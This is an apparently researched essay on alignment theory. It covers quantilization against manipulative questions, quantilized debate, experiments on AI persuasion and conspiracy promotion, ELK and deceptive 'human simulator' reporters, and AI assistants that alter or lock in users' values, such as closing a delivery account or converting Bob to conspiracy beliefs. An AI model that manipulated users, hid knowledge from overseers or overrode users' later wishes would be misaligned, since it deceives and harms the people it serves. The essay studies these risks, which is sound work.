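If one of a million equally likely questions would manipulate the user, p is one in a million. With q at 1%, the AI picks at random from the best 10,000 questions, so it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of asking the harmful one. With q at 0.001%, it picks from the best ten, and the chance can be as high as 1 in 10. An AI that always asked the top-ranked question would be certain to ask the harmful one if that question ranked first.

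The bound holds even if nobody knows which question is harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. Taylor also proved that quantilization gets the highest expected score of any strategy that makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before. Starting with the best option, it raises each option's probability to that limit until the probabilities add up to 1.

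Carey tested quantilization on three simple games in which the stated goal was a poor substitute for the real one. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and an AI trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. In all three games, quantilizers that learned from human play did better on the real goal than the maximizing AI. But in two of them, they did somewhat worse than an AI that just imitated the players. In the third, only the quantilizer with q at 1% clearly beat imitation.

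### How rare malicious questions have to be

Kosoy's argument also requires that finding a useful question take much less optimization than finding a malicious one. For the bound to be low, useful questions must be far more common than malicious ones under the trusted distribution. Suppose one question in 1,000 is useful, so the AI needs a q of about 0.1% to be fairly sure of asking one. If one question in a billion is malicious, the risk of asking a malicious one is at most one in a million, but if one in 2,000 is malicious, the bound rises to 50% and gives the user little protection.

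The premise is plausible for the most extreme kinds of manipulation. People routinely ask each other useful questions, but Kosoy doubts that anyone will soon be able to design a message that overrides a person's ability to reason. She also expects the AI to learn what makes questions harmful, which would let it choose more effective questions and stay further from dangerous ones.

Milder manipulation is a bigger problem because people constantly ask leading questions, flatter each other and mention only the options they like. If 1% of the questions in a distribution learned from people are manipulative, setting q to 1% only bounds the chance of choosing a manipulative question at 100%. Quantilization protects against harm that is rare under the trusted distribution, but it does little to prevent harmful behavior that is already common there.

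Repetition weakens the protection further. An AI that asks 1,000 questions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being malicious, has nearly a 10% chance of asking at least one malicious question. A series of questions can also be harmful even if each one is harmless by itself. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether they have ever forgotten to pay a bill, how that felt, whether they would like to worry less, whom they trust with money, and whether the robot should look after their accounts. A friend might ask any one of these. If each has a 1% chance of following from the conversation so far, the trusted distribution produces the whole sequence once in ten billion conversations, but a robot that picks from the top 1% at every step could produce it every time.

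The robot could instead apply quantilization once, to its plan for the whole conversation. The sequence would then be at most 100 times as likely, with a probability of no more than one in 100 million. But this makes optimization much weaker, because picking from the top 1% of five-question plans is only about as selective as picking from the top 40% at each question. Kosoy developed a more general version for sequences of decisions. It compares how common each situation is under the AI's policy and under the trusted policy, and penalizes the AI according to the largest factor of increase. She proved that a computer can find the best policy under this rule in polynomial time. Her proof assumes that the AI already knows how its actions change the situation, which in a conversation includes how each question affects the user.

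### Letting debates set the level of caution

Developers also have to choose q without knowing p. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q will seem to improve an AI's performance while the risk increases, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. To address this, Kosoy proposes a procedure she calls autocalibrated quantilized debate.

Kosoy worries that a superintelligent debater might find a statement that stops the judge from reasoning at all, which she calls "Lovecraftian" after the horror writer. An opponent can't help, because the judge can no longer weigh a rebuttal. Each debater therefore uses quantilization to choose what to say. If q is too high, the debaters will be too weak to answer the questions people most need answered, such as how to prevent a disaster caused by AI. If q is too low, they might find a Lovecraftian statement and use it on the judge. Kosoy expects some values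 in between to work.

To find it, developers prepare a sequence of settings, from very cautious to less cautious, in steps small enough not to jump over the workable range. At the first setting, the debaters argue about whether moving to the second is a good idea. If the judge says yes, the developers move to the second setting, where the debaters argue about moving to the third. At the first "no", the developers stay at the setting they are in and use it to debate the question they care about.

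Suppose developers start with q at 10% and halve it each time. If p is one in a million and they accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, they should go no lower than 1%. The judge should approve the moves to 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, and refuse the move to 0.625%, where the bound is 1 in 6,250. An earlier, more cautious debate approves each setting before it is used, so nobody has to rely on a debater's assurance that its own setting is safe.

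But the debaters don't know p either, and cautious ones may be too weak to estimate it. One mistaken "yes" exposes the judge to less cautious debaters, who then argue about the next step. Kosoy also points out that quantilized debate is not exactly zero-sum, so the designers would have to stop the two sides from cooperating. Because a series of debates with people might take too long, she would train a system to predict the verdicts. She considers this easier than predicting everything a person would say, since a verdict is a simple outcome.

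In the replies, one critic argued that the procedure adjusts the wrong thing, because the hard part is choosing the trusted distribution and the score the AI tries to raise, and a well-chosen q can't make up for getting those wrong. Kosoy answered that debate already has a clear score, the judge's ruling, and that she had proposed three specific distributions, whereas nobody had a good way to choose q. One distribution treats all statements as equally likely, another favors statements that short, fast programs can produce, and the third imitates human debaters. She conceded that someone would have to choose settings for the one based on programs and called this a real weakness, though she suspected that safety depends less on those settings.

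All three options have drawbacks. If all strings of text are equally likely, almost all of them are gibberish, and useful statements are rare too. The critic preferred imitation, with a filter to remove debates too strange for anyone to judge reliably. Kosoy agreed that human debaters make the safety argument especially strong, but doubted that an AI could predict such complex behavior reliably enough.

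The critic also asked how people would correct the AI later, instead of being stuck with their original choices. Kosoy replied that each debate is a separate event, so developers can change the AI between debates, and that a debater has no incentive to resist. This answers the worry about an AI that fights its developers, but it is less reassuring about manipulation, because people who were manipulated in a debate may see nothing to correct.

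Another objection was that the AI will look for answers that win debates, and that these may stop being good answers if it searches hard enough. Kosoy replied that a bad answer that survives every attack should be harder to find than a good one. She argued that people don't stumble on plans for dealing with dangerous AI that are deceptive in this way, and could hardly invent one on purpose. This is a reasonable argument for cautious settings, which keep the debaters close to what people would say, but it is little help in judging how far the settings can safely go.

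### How far AI arguments shift beliefs

Experiments on persuasion give a rough idea of how much optimization it takes to influence someone. One of the largest is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), with 18,978 conversations. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved them about 13 points towards the side it argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and ordinary online workers 4.7.

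The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

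*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true conclusions have an advantage. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued for or against it. In the first two versions below, the AI was free to lie. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

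| Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The AI raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it, and the standard safeguards made little difference. People also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. But the simple instruction to be accurate removed most of the harmful effect and little of the helpful one. In the version without safeguards, the researchers later told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This supports Kosoy's idea of pairing each annotation with a refutation, although her user would not have a researcher to tell them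 which text to trust.

Whether an AI is told to persuade matters little to how much it changes people's beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments with no instruction to persuade lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one told to persuade. An AI that tried to persuade without using facts lowered it by only 3.8 points. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also found that spoken conversations with an AI shifted opinions even when it had no instructions to persuade.

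An AI influences people much less when it has to wait for the subject to come up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on the policy, this would have been a difference of about 1 percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

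This result is good news about hidden political influence, and it fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that success in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion. It is weaker evidence that many small influences are harmless, because even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics, 40% of the stealth group never saw the policy mentioned, and the average participant had only two or three conversations that touched on it. Dialogic RL is closer to the open conversation, since its AI chooses the subject and the user has agreed to respond.

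The experiments are consistent with Kosoy's premise for extreme manipulation but not for ordinary influence. None of these AIs took control of anyone's mind, and most people kept most of their original view. But a shift of ten points evidently takes very little optimization, since the AIs were following simple instructions, or none, and were not searching through millions of messages for the most effective one. If even 5% of the conversations in a trusted distribution have that much influence, p/q is 5 when q is 1%, so the bound rules out nothing. Developers would need other protections against such influence, such as short messages, a requirement to be accurate, and a reply from the other side.

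Value learning has a separate problem because the effect fades. If an argument moves a user by 13 points just before they answer a question, the AI records the shifted answer. Months later, the user has mostly returned to their old view, but the AI may still be acting on the new one. Dialogic RL could fix this because it treats later answers as correct, but only if the AI asks the question again.

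### Persuasion and manipulation

An AI that never influenced its user would have to withhold facts the user would want to know. The aim is therefore to allow some kinds of influence and prevent others. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the usual distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them.

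This definition works well for a single argument but less well for many in quick succession. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the AI made a checkable claim about every 23 seconds. People could in principle inspect these reasons, but they had no time to. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A rule that permits any influence based on reasons would permit this kind of persuasion too. Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, because an AI can mislead with a one-sided selection of facts. That may partly explain why the AI in Costello and colleagues' study still raised belief by 4.6 points when told to be accurate.

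Intent is no better as a criterion, since conversations not meant to persuade shifted beliefs about as much. A more promising test is whether a change of mind survives when the person learns how it came about. The false beliefs in Costello and colleagues' study failed this test, because they disappeared once people learned that the AI had misled them. The effect in *Just the Facts* at least did not depend on hiding the AI's purpose. Kosoy's later work gives a formal account of which changes in a user's values are legitimate, but researchers can already run this simpler test.

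The test fails when an AI has thoroughly corrupted a person's judgment, because that person would approve of the change however fully someone explained it. Quantilization is meant to prevent such extreme cases but mostly misses ordinary deception, which the test can catch, so an AI that questions people would need both.

Questions are harder to assess than arguments, because they can influence someone without stating anything. A rule against inaccurate claims would not stop a robot from asking about recent burglaries just before it asks how much its owner values a security camera. The robot could ask about the camera again on another day, in different words and without first mentioning burglaries. If the two answers differ greatly, it should not rely on either as a record of what the owner wants.

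## What the user believes about the AI's own model of the world

Even an honest user whom nobody is influencing can answer a different question from the one the AI meant. Every question in Dialogic RL is about M, the AI's model of the world, which includes how the world responds to the AI's actions. The user therefore needs beliefs about what would happen if the AI acted differently. These beliefs are hard to make precise when other people can predict the AI and act on their predictions.

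### When others can predict the AI

Suppose a household robot looks after its owner's garden, and the owner exchanges produce with a neighbor every week. Each side packs a closed crate before seeing the other's. The neighbor has a copy of the robot's program, which she runs in advance to predict whether the robot will share the harvest or keep it. If she expects the robot to share, she fills her crate. Otherwise she sends it empty. The exchange earns the owner the following points.

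| | Robot shares | Robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor trusts the robot | 10 | 11 |
| Neighbor distrusts the robot | 1 | 2 |

When the robot asks what will happen if it keeps the harvest this week, the owner can reasonably understand "if" in two ways. They might say 11, because the neighbor has already packed a full crate and nothing the robot does now can empty it. Or they might say 2, because the neighbor would have found out that the robot was going to keep everything.

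An AI that holds the prediction fixed will keep the harvest, because keeping is worth one more point in either row. But the neighbor will foresee this, so the owner will get 2 points a week instead of 10.

Decision theorists have studied puzzles like this for decades. Some alignment researchers tried to solve them by starting from an objective description of the universe. The agent would find every copy of itself there, and anything else whose behavior is logically tied to its own, and imagine controlling all of it. Kosoy notes that nobody found a rigorous definition that worked in all the standard cases. She thinks it is a mistake to expect counterfactuals to have a meaning independent of the observer, so she starts from what they mean to the user.

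Her solution assumes that users can think of themselves as having chosen the AI's policy, much as the owner chose which robot to buy. The policy is then the user's action, and everything the AI later does and observes is part of the outcome. The user's beliefs form a map

$$\sigma: \Pi \to \Delta\big((A \times O)^{\omega}\big)$$

Here Π is the set of possible policies, A is the set of the AI's actions, and O is the set of its observations. An element of (A × O)^ω is a complete history of actions and observations, and Δ stands for probability distributions over such histories. For each policy π, σ(π) is a probability distribution over the histories the AI might go through if the user had chosen π. The AI acts as π prescribes in all of these histories.

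In the garden, choosing a robot that shares leads to 10 points and choosing one that keeps leads to 2. The map can also include the neighbor's mistakes. If the neighbor predicts correctly with probability a, a sharing robot earns 1 + 9a points on average and a keeping robot earns 11 − 9a. The owner should want a sharing robot as long as the neighbor is right more than about 56% of the time.

### Turning the user's beliefs into a model for the AI

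The AI can't fit this map into an ordinary model of its environment, which gives the probability of the next observation from the history so far and the latest action, because the neighbor's crate depends on what the robot's program would do later. Kosoy therefore translates the map into an incomplete model, which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest to an imaginary adversary, and the AI chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

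Kosoy calls the adversary Murphy, after Murphy's law. Murphy first guesses the AI's policy, without showing the AI the guess. The world then behaves as the user would expect if the guess were right. If the AI departs from the guessed policy, it immediately enters a permanent state of maximal reward, which Kosoy calls Nirvana.

| | Murphy guesses "share" | Murphy guesses "keep" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
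| Robot shares | 10 | Maximal reward | 10 |
| Robot keeps | Maximal reward | 2 | 2 |

Murphy wants the robot to do badly, so he avoids wrong guesses. The robot then compares 10 with 2 and shares. Write V(π, π′) for the expected return when the AI follows π and Murphy has guessed π′. As long as every wrong guess can come to light,

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, V(\pi, \pi') = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma(\pi)}[U]$$

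The AI ranks policies just as the user would when deciding which AI to run.

The AI also adopts the user's view of when the program is chosen. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin. On tails, she asks the AI for 0.1 points. On heads, she gives it 1 point, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. A user who imagines choosing the program before the toss will want an AI that pays, because it earns 0.45 points on average and one that refuses earns nothing. A user who imagines choosing after the coin has landed on tails will want the AI to refuse. The AI will act on whichever answer goes into the map.

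The map can also represent the owner's uncertainty. If the owner can't say whether the neighbor reads the program or tosses a coin, Murphy chooses between those two possibilities and also guesses the policy. If the neighbor tosses a coin, sharing is worth 5.5 points on average and keeping is worth 6.5. In the worst case, sharing is now worth 5.5 and keeping is still worth 2, so the robot shares.

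An AI that acts at random is harder to handle, because a single action can't prove a probability wrong. Kosoy solves this by imagining a gambler who bets on the AI's actions at odds set by Murphy's guesses. Suppose Murphy keeps giving the robot a 25% chance of sharing. The gambler wins $3 each time it shares and loses $1 each time it doesn't, so the gambler breaks even on average if Murphy is right. If the robot really shares half the time, the gambler gains an average of $1 a round, and the growing winnings show that Murphy's guesses are wrong.

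Developers could explain to the user what "if the AI does this" means in the AI's model, or they could let the formal language refer to the user's own counterfactuals and have the AI translate them into its own model. The second option seems much better because an owner can say what they would expect from a robot that shares without ever hearing about Murphy.

They can't do this for every policy, though. A robot that faces 100 different yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic policies. The AI would have to infer most of the map from a few answers, which again assumes that the user's beliefs follow patterns.

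### Is the maximal reward a cheat?

Many readers find it strange to build an AI's model of the world around Nirvana, a reward that doesn't exist. One commenter compared it to a proof by contradiction, and suspected that nearly everything worth doing with Nirvana could be done more naturally without it. Kosoy replied that she wasn't sure she liked it either, but it didn't seem that bad, and she would be interested in a solution without it.

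Another commenter worried that this might solve a different puzzle, because it replaces the payoff the table already gives for a wrong prediction by the neighbor with an enormous reward. Kosoy's answer was to judge the agent by its behavior. If it faces the same situation repeatedly, it learns to collect the 10 points, however odd its internal picture may be. If the neighbor makes mistakes, the agent can treat her as a perfect predictor plus random noise. It then uses the real payoffs for her mistakes and reserves Nirvana for a wrong guess by Murphy.

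The reward for exposing a wrong guess doesn't have to be infinite. In the coin example, 2 points are enough. If Murphy guesses that the robot will refuse and it pays, the robot gets nothing on heads and 1.9 on tails, an average of 0.95. That is more than the 0.45 it gets when he guesses correctly, so he has no reason to guess wrong.

I find the behavioral defense convincing where it applies, but it fails when a wrong guess can never come to light.

 

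Suppose the neighbor leaves her crate open, so that the robot sees whether it is full before deciding. Murphy can guess that the robot would keep the harvest even after seeing a full crate. The crate then arrives empty, so a robot that would have shared can't prove him wrong and gets 2 points, the same as a robot that always keeps. If the neighbor sends a full crate 1% of the time regardless of her prediction, the robot can sometimes show that the guess was wrong by sharing. Any reward above 11 points for doing so makes sharing the better policy, and a reward of 802 or more gives sharing its full value of 10.

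Kosoy has leaned towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed in the version without noise, because they would have to choose well in a situation they consider impossible. Real predictors are rarely perfect, so failing in that version matters less in practice than the number of policies a user would need beliefs about.

### When the concepts change

The garden example assumes that the owner and the robot mean the same thing by "share" and "harvest". But an AI may describe the world in a very different ontology, which can change as it learns. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, or at all. The agent's goal would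 then have no clear meaning in its own model of the world, which is called an ontological crisis.

Developers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

His alternative is to translate the new model into the old one. Each new state s corresponds to the old states s′ with probabilities φ(s′ | s), and its value is the average

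$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

A program looks for translations between the two models, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor with four locations, and which then discovers that there are five. The best translation from ten runs matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old middle ones. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other location had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

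The result is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same translation would make the new second location worth 1 and the middle one worth about 0.5. Whether 0.5 is reasonable depends on why anyone wanted the agent to stand in the original location, which can't be determined from the structure of the corridor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for large models. Lang and Forré also use a linear translation between ontologies, but to interpret an evaluator's feedback.

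### Values that point to things in a person's head

A person and an AI can have mismatched concepts from the start. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) attributes the difficulty to people mostly valuing latent variables, meaning things they infer rather than observe. For example, they want other people to be happy, not just to look happy. The problem is to find what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in the AI's model.

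An AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds can still misread their values, because people judge only what the pictures show. In Wentworth's example, a genocide is taking place in one world but doesn't appear in the pictures, so a person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If another set of pictures includes news reports of mass graves, the person ranks the world they show low. The AI may conclude that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one.

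To rank the AI's possible actions, people have to predict what those actions would do, and they may lack the concepts to understand some of them, as a premodern thinker would with genetic engineering. Watching what people do also misses some of their values. For example, we can't tell from someone's choices how much they care about the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

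If the AI uses the user's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but a better model may not include the things the user values. Dialogic RL starts from the user's model because subjective regret depends on the user's own beliefs. It relies on the user's trust in better methods to improve the predictions.

Many human concepts probably have counterparts in the AI's model of the world. Wentworth points out that even an alien would notice that trees form a repeated pattern and that studying one tree helps to predict others. Ghosts are a harder case, because someone may value their happiness even though ghosts don't exist. A commenter saw no crisis here, because a person who doesn't believe in ghosts can still want them to be happy if they exist.

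Demski responded with a harder example, in which people justify almost all their values by the need to make their ancestors happy, and believe that the ancestors still exist and can be pleased or upset. If they stopped believing this, they might drop the values that depended on it. They might keep all their values without justifying them by the ancestors, or keep them under a more abstract idea of making ancestors happy. Or they might keep most of them and change only those that ancestor worship had distorted.

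Suppose such a person looks after a family orchard and refuses to speak to a cousin their grandfather disowned. Depending on the response, they might sell the orchard, keep it because they love it, keep it in their grandfather's memory, or keep it and call the cousin. Knowing that the grandfather is gone doesn't tell an AI which of these to help with.

Demski concludes that designers shouldn't impose a translation, because people have preferences about how their own concepts are revised. The AI should learn which ways of revising them people would endorse. Wentworth is more hopeful that a general method could find the right correspondence in most cases and report failure in the rest. The two views are fairly compatible, since an AI could use such a method for trees and ask the person about the ancestors.

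Kosoy's formal version keeps the user's concepts fixed but leaves much about them unspecified. Every hypothesis the AI considers must include an interpretation that translates its detailed states into the user's coarser ones. If the user cares whether a plant is healthy, one hypothesis might explain its brown leaves by a virus and another by a fungus, but both must specify which states count as "healthy". This lets an AI learn biology while keeping the goal of a healthy plant. It works less well for the ancestors, because every hypothesis must include something that counts as the ancestors, even if the user would rather give up the idea.

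### Getting honest answers from an AI that knows more

The mismatch also affects the AI's answers to its user. Christiano distinguished two ways an AI could answer a question about the world. It could translate its own picture of what is happening into the person's concepts, or it could work out what the person would see and predict what they would conclude. The two answers differ when appearances are misleading, for example because someone has hacked a camera.

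In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a research problem, usually called ELK. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake in front of the camera. An AI that can predict such a video must in some sense know about the theft. The problem is how to train it to tell people.

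The obvious method is to add a part called a reporter to the AI and train it on questions people can answer with confidence. This is meant to produce a direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, but it could produce a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe. If people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, a perfectly informed direct translator and a perfect human simulator both score 1,000. If people get 20 wrong, the direct translator scores 980 and the human simulator still scores 1,000.

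Christiano and colleagues argue that debate and similar methods would help by making people better informed, but might not be enough even if they worked as intended. Training may discover useful patterns more efficiently than any AI can explain them to people. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that developers can practically produce, and still hide a theft that depends on something this person doesn't understand. Adopting the AI's model themselves might not solve the problem for people either, because the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond".

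Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters for complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a model of human thinking. But a direct translator becomes more complex as the AI's model grows, while the human simulator stays the same size. Penalties for computation time and for inconsistent answers look more promising, but they could still imagine cases in which these would favor a dishonest reporter. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

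The project covers only questions with clear answers. A question that rests on a mistaken concept is too vague to show that a method has failed, but Christiano and colleagues describe the answers they would hope for. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus spread among them, the AI should ideally say that miasma was present, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. If someone poisoned the guests, it should not blame miasma.

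One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ, although answers can differ without being true.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This shows that a model's knowledge can be accessible when its output is false. The result is much weaker evidence about AIs with unfamiliar concepts, because the researchers planted the errors and knew the correct answers.

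### What questions and answers can settle

Dialogic RL avoids part of this problem because its AI states its questions in a formal language with exact definitions, so nobody has to guess which part of a neural network represents the diamond. But the user still relies on annotations to understand those definitions. An AI that learns from which annotations users accept is in much the same position as the reporter. It can explain what a formula means or write whatever the user will find convincing, and the two approaches give the same result wherever users can check the explanation.

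Suppose the robot asks how much the owner values having their grandmother's ring in the safe, but its formula only requires the camera in the safe to show a ring. One refutation could be that a photograph held in front of the lens would also satisfy the formula. The owner would understand this at once and reject the annotation. If the trick depended on physics the owner had never heard of, the refutation could still include the claim that the formula might be true with the ring gone, but the owner would have to accept that claim on trust.

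Questions are more useful when the difficulty lies in what the user wants. The robot can ask whether the owner imagines choosing its program before or after the neighbor packs her crate. It can ask someone who no longer believes in ancestral spirits what should happen to the orchard. Knowing more about gardens or ghosts would not give it these answers. But the person may not have an answer yet, and how the robot describes the options may influence which one they choose.

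## Users who change their minds and harm that cannot be undone

Subjective regret makes sense only if the user starts with one set of beliefs and updates it by Bayes' rule. Real people also change their minds because they are tired, because a question reminds them of something, or for reasons they can't name. The first version of Dialogic RL relied on the user's latest answer, which is a poor rule when someone has just talked the user into something. Kosoy later proposed a definition of regret that doesn't require a stable user.

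### One user as many players

Someone who sets an alarm for six may want to keep sleeping when it rings. Economists call such preferences dynamically inconsistent, and often treat the evening self and the morning self as two players in a game. Kosoy extends this idea from preferences to beliefs.

In her game, every history h, meaning everything the AI has done and observed so far, has its own player. That player is the user with the beliefs and reward function they would have at that point. Each player controls only the AI's next action. An equilibrium is a policy that no player would want to depart from on their turn, given what later players will do.

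Write V_h for the value that the player at h expects in equilibrium. Write Q_h(a) for what the same player expects if the AI takes action a now and returns to the equilibrium afterwards. The gap between the two is a Bellman error, the cost of one wrong move as the user judges it at that moment. Regret adds up these errors over the histories that really occur, discounting later errors like later rewards:

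$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\big(V_{h_t} - Q_{h_t}(a_t)\big)\right]$$

For a user who updates by the standard rule, or who never changes their beliefs at all, this equals ordinary subjective regret.

Suppose a household robot's owner has inherited a violin and can sell it or give it to a niece. Both choices are final. The owner isn't sure which of two things they care about more and thinks each is equally likely.

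| | If family matters more | If money matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Give the violin away | 10 | 2 |
| Sell it | 0 | 8 |

Giving it away is worth 6 points on average and selling it is worth 4. The robot can also wait a month, which loses 1 point. If the owner uses the month to work out what they care about, they will end up with 10 or 8 points, an average of 9, so waiting is worth 9 − 1 = 8. But a dealer may instead wear the owner down until they want to sell regardless. By the owner's present values, waiting is then worth only 4 − 1 = 3. If p is the probability the owner gives to working out what they care about rather than being worn down, the robot should wait when 8p + 3(1 − p) is more than 6, that is, when p is above 60%.

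If p is 20% and the robot waits anyway, it gives up 6 points for an expected 4, so waiting has a Bellman error of 2. If the dealer then succeeds and the robot sells the violin, the sale adds no further regret, because the owner now wants to sell.

This calculation replaces the separate commitment mechanism in the original scheme. The robot needs no special rule about when to demand a firm answer, because the owner's opinion of their own future judgment determines how much waiting is worth. Sometimes the robot needn't wait, because it can predict what the owner would conclude from their current beliefs and its own observations.

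Kosoy sees another advantage over proposals in which an AI predicts what a person would write after years of thought and acts on the prediction. In some of the futures the predicting AI considers, a hostile AI may have taken over and be writing the answer. A user who knows about this danger will trust answers from such futures less, and so will an AI that relies on the user's beliefs, but this doesn't protect a user who has never thought of the danger.

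### Learning about values and having them altered

In Kosoy's game, each player has a reward function but may be unsure what it is. She can therefore call a change legitimate if it improves the user's beliefs about their own reward function, as a month of reflection might, and illegitimate if it replaces the reward function, as the dealer would. The AI has an incentive to prevent illegitimate changes and to encourage legitimate ones, since better-informed players make better choices by the current user's standards.

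The incentive to prevent change can lead the AI to act against what its user later wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Under Kosoy's rule, the assistant would place the order, because the later Alice controls that action. But if it foresaw the request, it would have a reason to make ordering harder beforehand, perhaps by closing her delivery account.

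The two kinds of change are also hard for an observer to tell apart. An owner who wanted to keep a violin in March and sell it in April gives the same answers whether they have learned something or given in to a dealer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Kosoy's definition doesn't settle this. The AI has to rely on what the user believes about how their values work.

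Carroll and colleagues show that ratings alone can't determine whether an AI should change what a user wants. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his AI showed him some, he would become a believer and want more. He would rate the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Most people would object to this, but many would approve if the same ratings came from a student who dreaded poetry lessons and came to love them.

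An AI that follows Bob's initial values would leave him alone. But if he had started as a believer, it would keep him one and convert him back if he ever stopped believing. Kosoy's rule does better here, because the AI would serve Bob as a skeptic if he lost his belief. But while he still believed, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories to protect his current values, unless he suspected that he was wrong about what he valued. An AI that protects a reward function from change will also prevent some changes that the person would later be glad of.

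### When the AI cannot model the user

Kosoy then found a gap in her proposal. A regret bound of this kind assumes realizability, which means that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner can represent. Here, the AI must be able to model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing. The AI may still use some patterns in the user's beliefs, but it is unknown whether these will be enough.

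The most worrying AI is therefore one of intermediate ability, powerful enough to do catastrophic damage but unable to model its user well enough to know that it shouldn't. Developers would probably build such an AI before a more capable one.

Kosoy's solution is to add a weaker requirement that the AI must not fail catastrophically in any world that satisfies a few basic assumptions. For instance, the baseline policy and most questions must be fairly safe, and people's beliefs must not change too fast. The AI doesn't have to find the best policy in all these worlds, which would be impossible.

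### Measuring dangerousness

To make this exact, take any event S that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a software update. One policy, π_base→S, follows the baseline until S happens. Another, π_learn→S, follows the learning AI until S happens. From then on, both switch to the policy that is best by the user's beliefs. The dangerousness of the learning AI with respect to S is

$$D_S = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_{\text{base}\to S}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_{\text{learn}\to S}]$$

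If this is zero or negative, running the AI until S is no worse than running the baseline.

Take a robot that tidies a garden shed for ten days, after which its owner will install a much better gardening program. The baseline is to do nothing, which earns 0 points. The robot earns 1 point a day, but there is a probability p that it throws away a jar of seeds from a rare bean. The new program can earn 100 points with the seeds and 20 without them. Ignoring discounting,

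$$D_S = 100 - \big(10 + 100(1-p) + 20p\big) = 80p - 10$$

When p is 5%, dangerousness is −6, so the owner should let the robot tidy. At 20%, it rises to +6, so the owner should leave the robot switched off.

The event S is necessary because losing the seeds does no harm during the ten days. Without S, a comparison over those days would favor the robot by 10 points whatever the value of p. An AI could then meet the requirement while destroying opportunities that only a later, better AI could have used.

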